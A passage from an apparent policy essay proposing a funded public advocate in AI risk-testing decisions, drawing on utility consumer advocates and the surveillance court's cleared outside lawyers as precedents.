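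Funded public advocates would argue for the unorganised public. Many American states pay an office to represent consumers when electricity companies ask to raise prices. Adam Fremeth, Guy Holburn and Pablo Spiller found in 2014 that regulators tended to allow the companies lower returns in states with such an office, although those states may already have been tougher on companies.

For AI, an advocate could argue for the public when officials decide which risks to test for or how long a review should last. Such an office might cost a few million dollars a year, and in a classified project its staff would need clearances. One precedent is the secret court that approves surveillance for American intelligence agencies, which since 2015 has been able to call on outside lawyers with clearances to challenge the government's arguments. The judges choose whether to invite these lawyers, and they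 usually decide not to. An AI advocate should therefore have the right to take part without an invitation, and to see the test results that the labs and the officials have seen.
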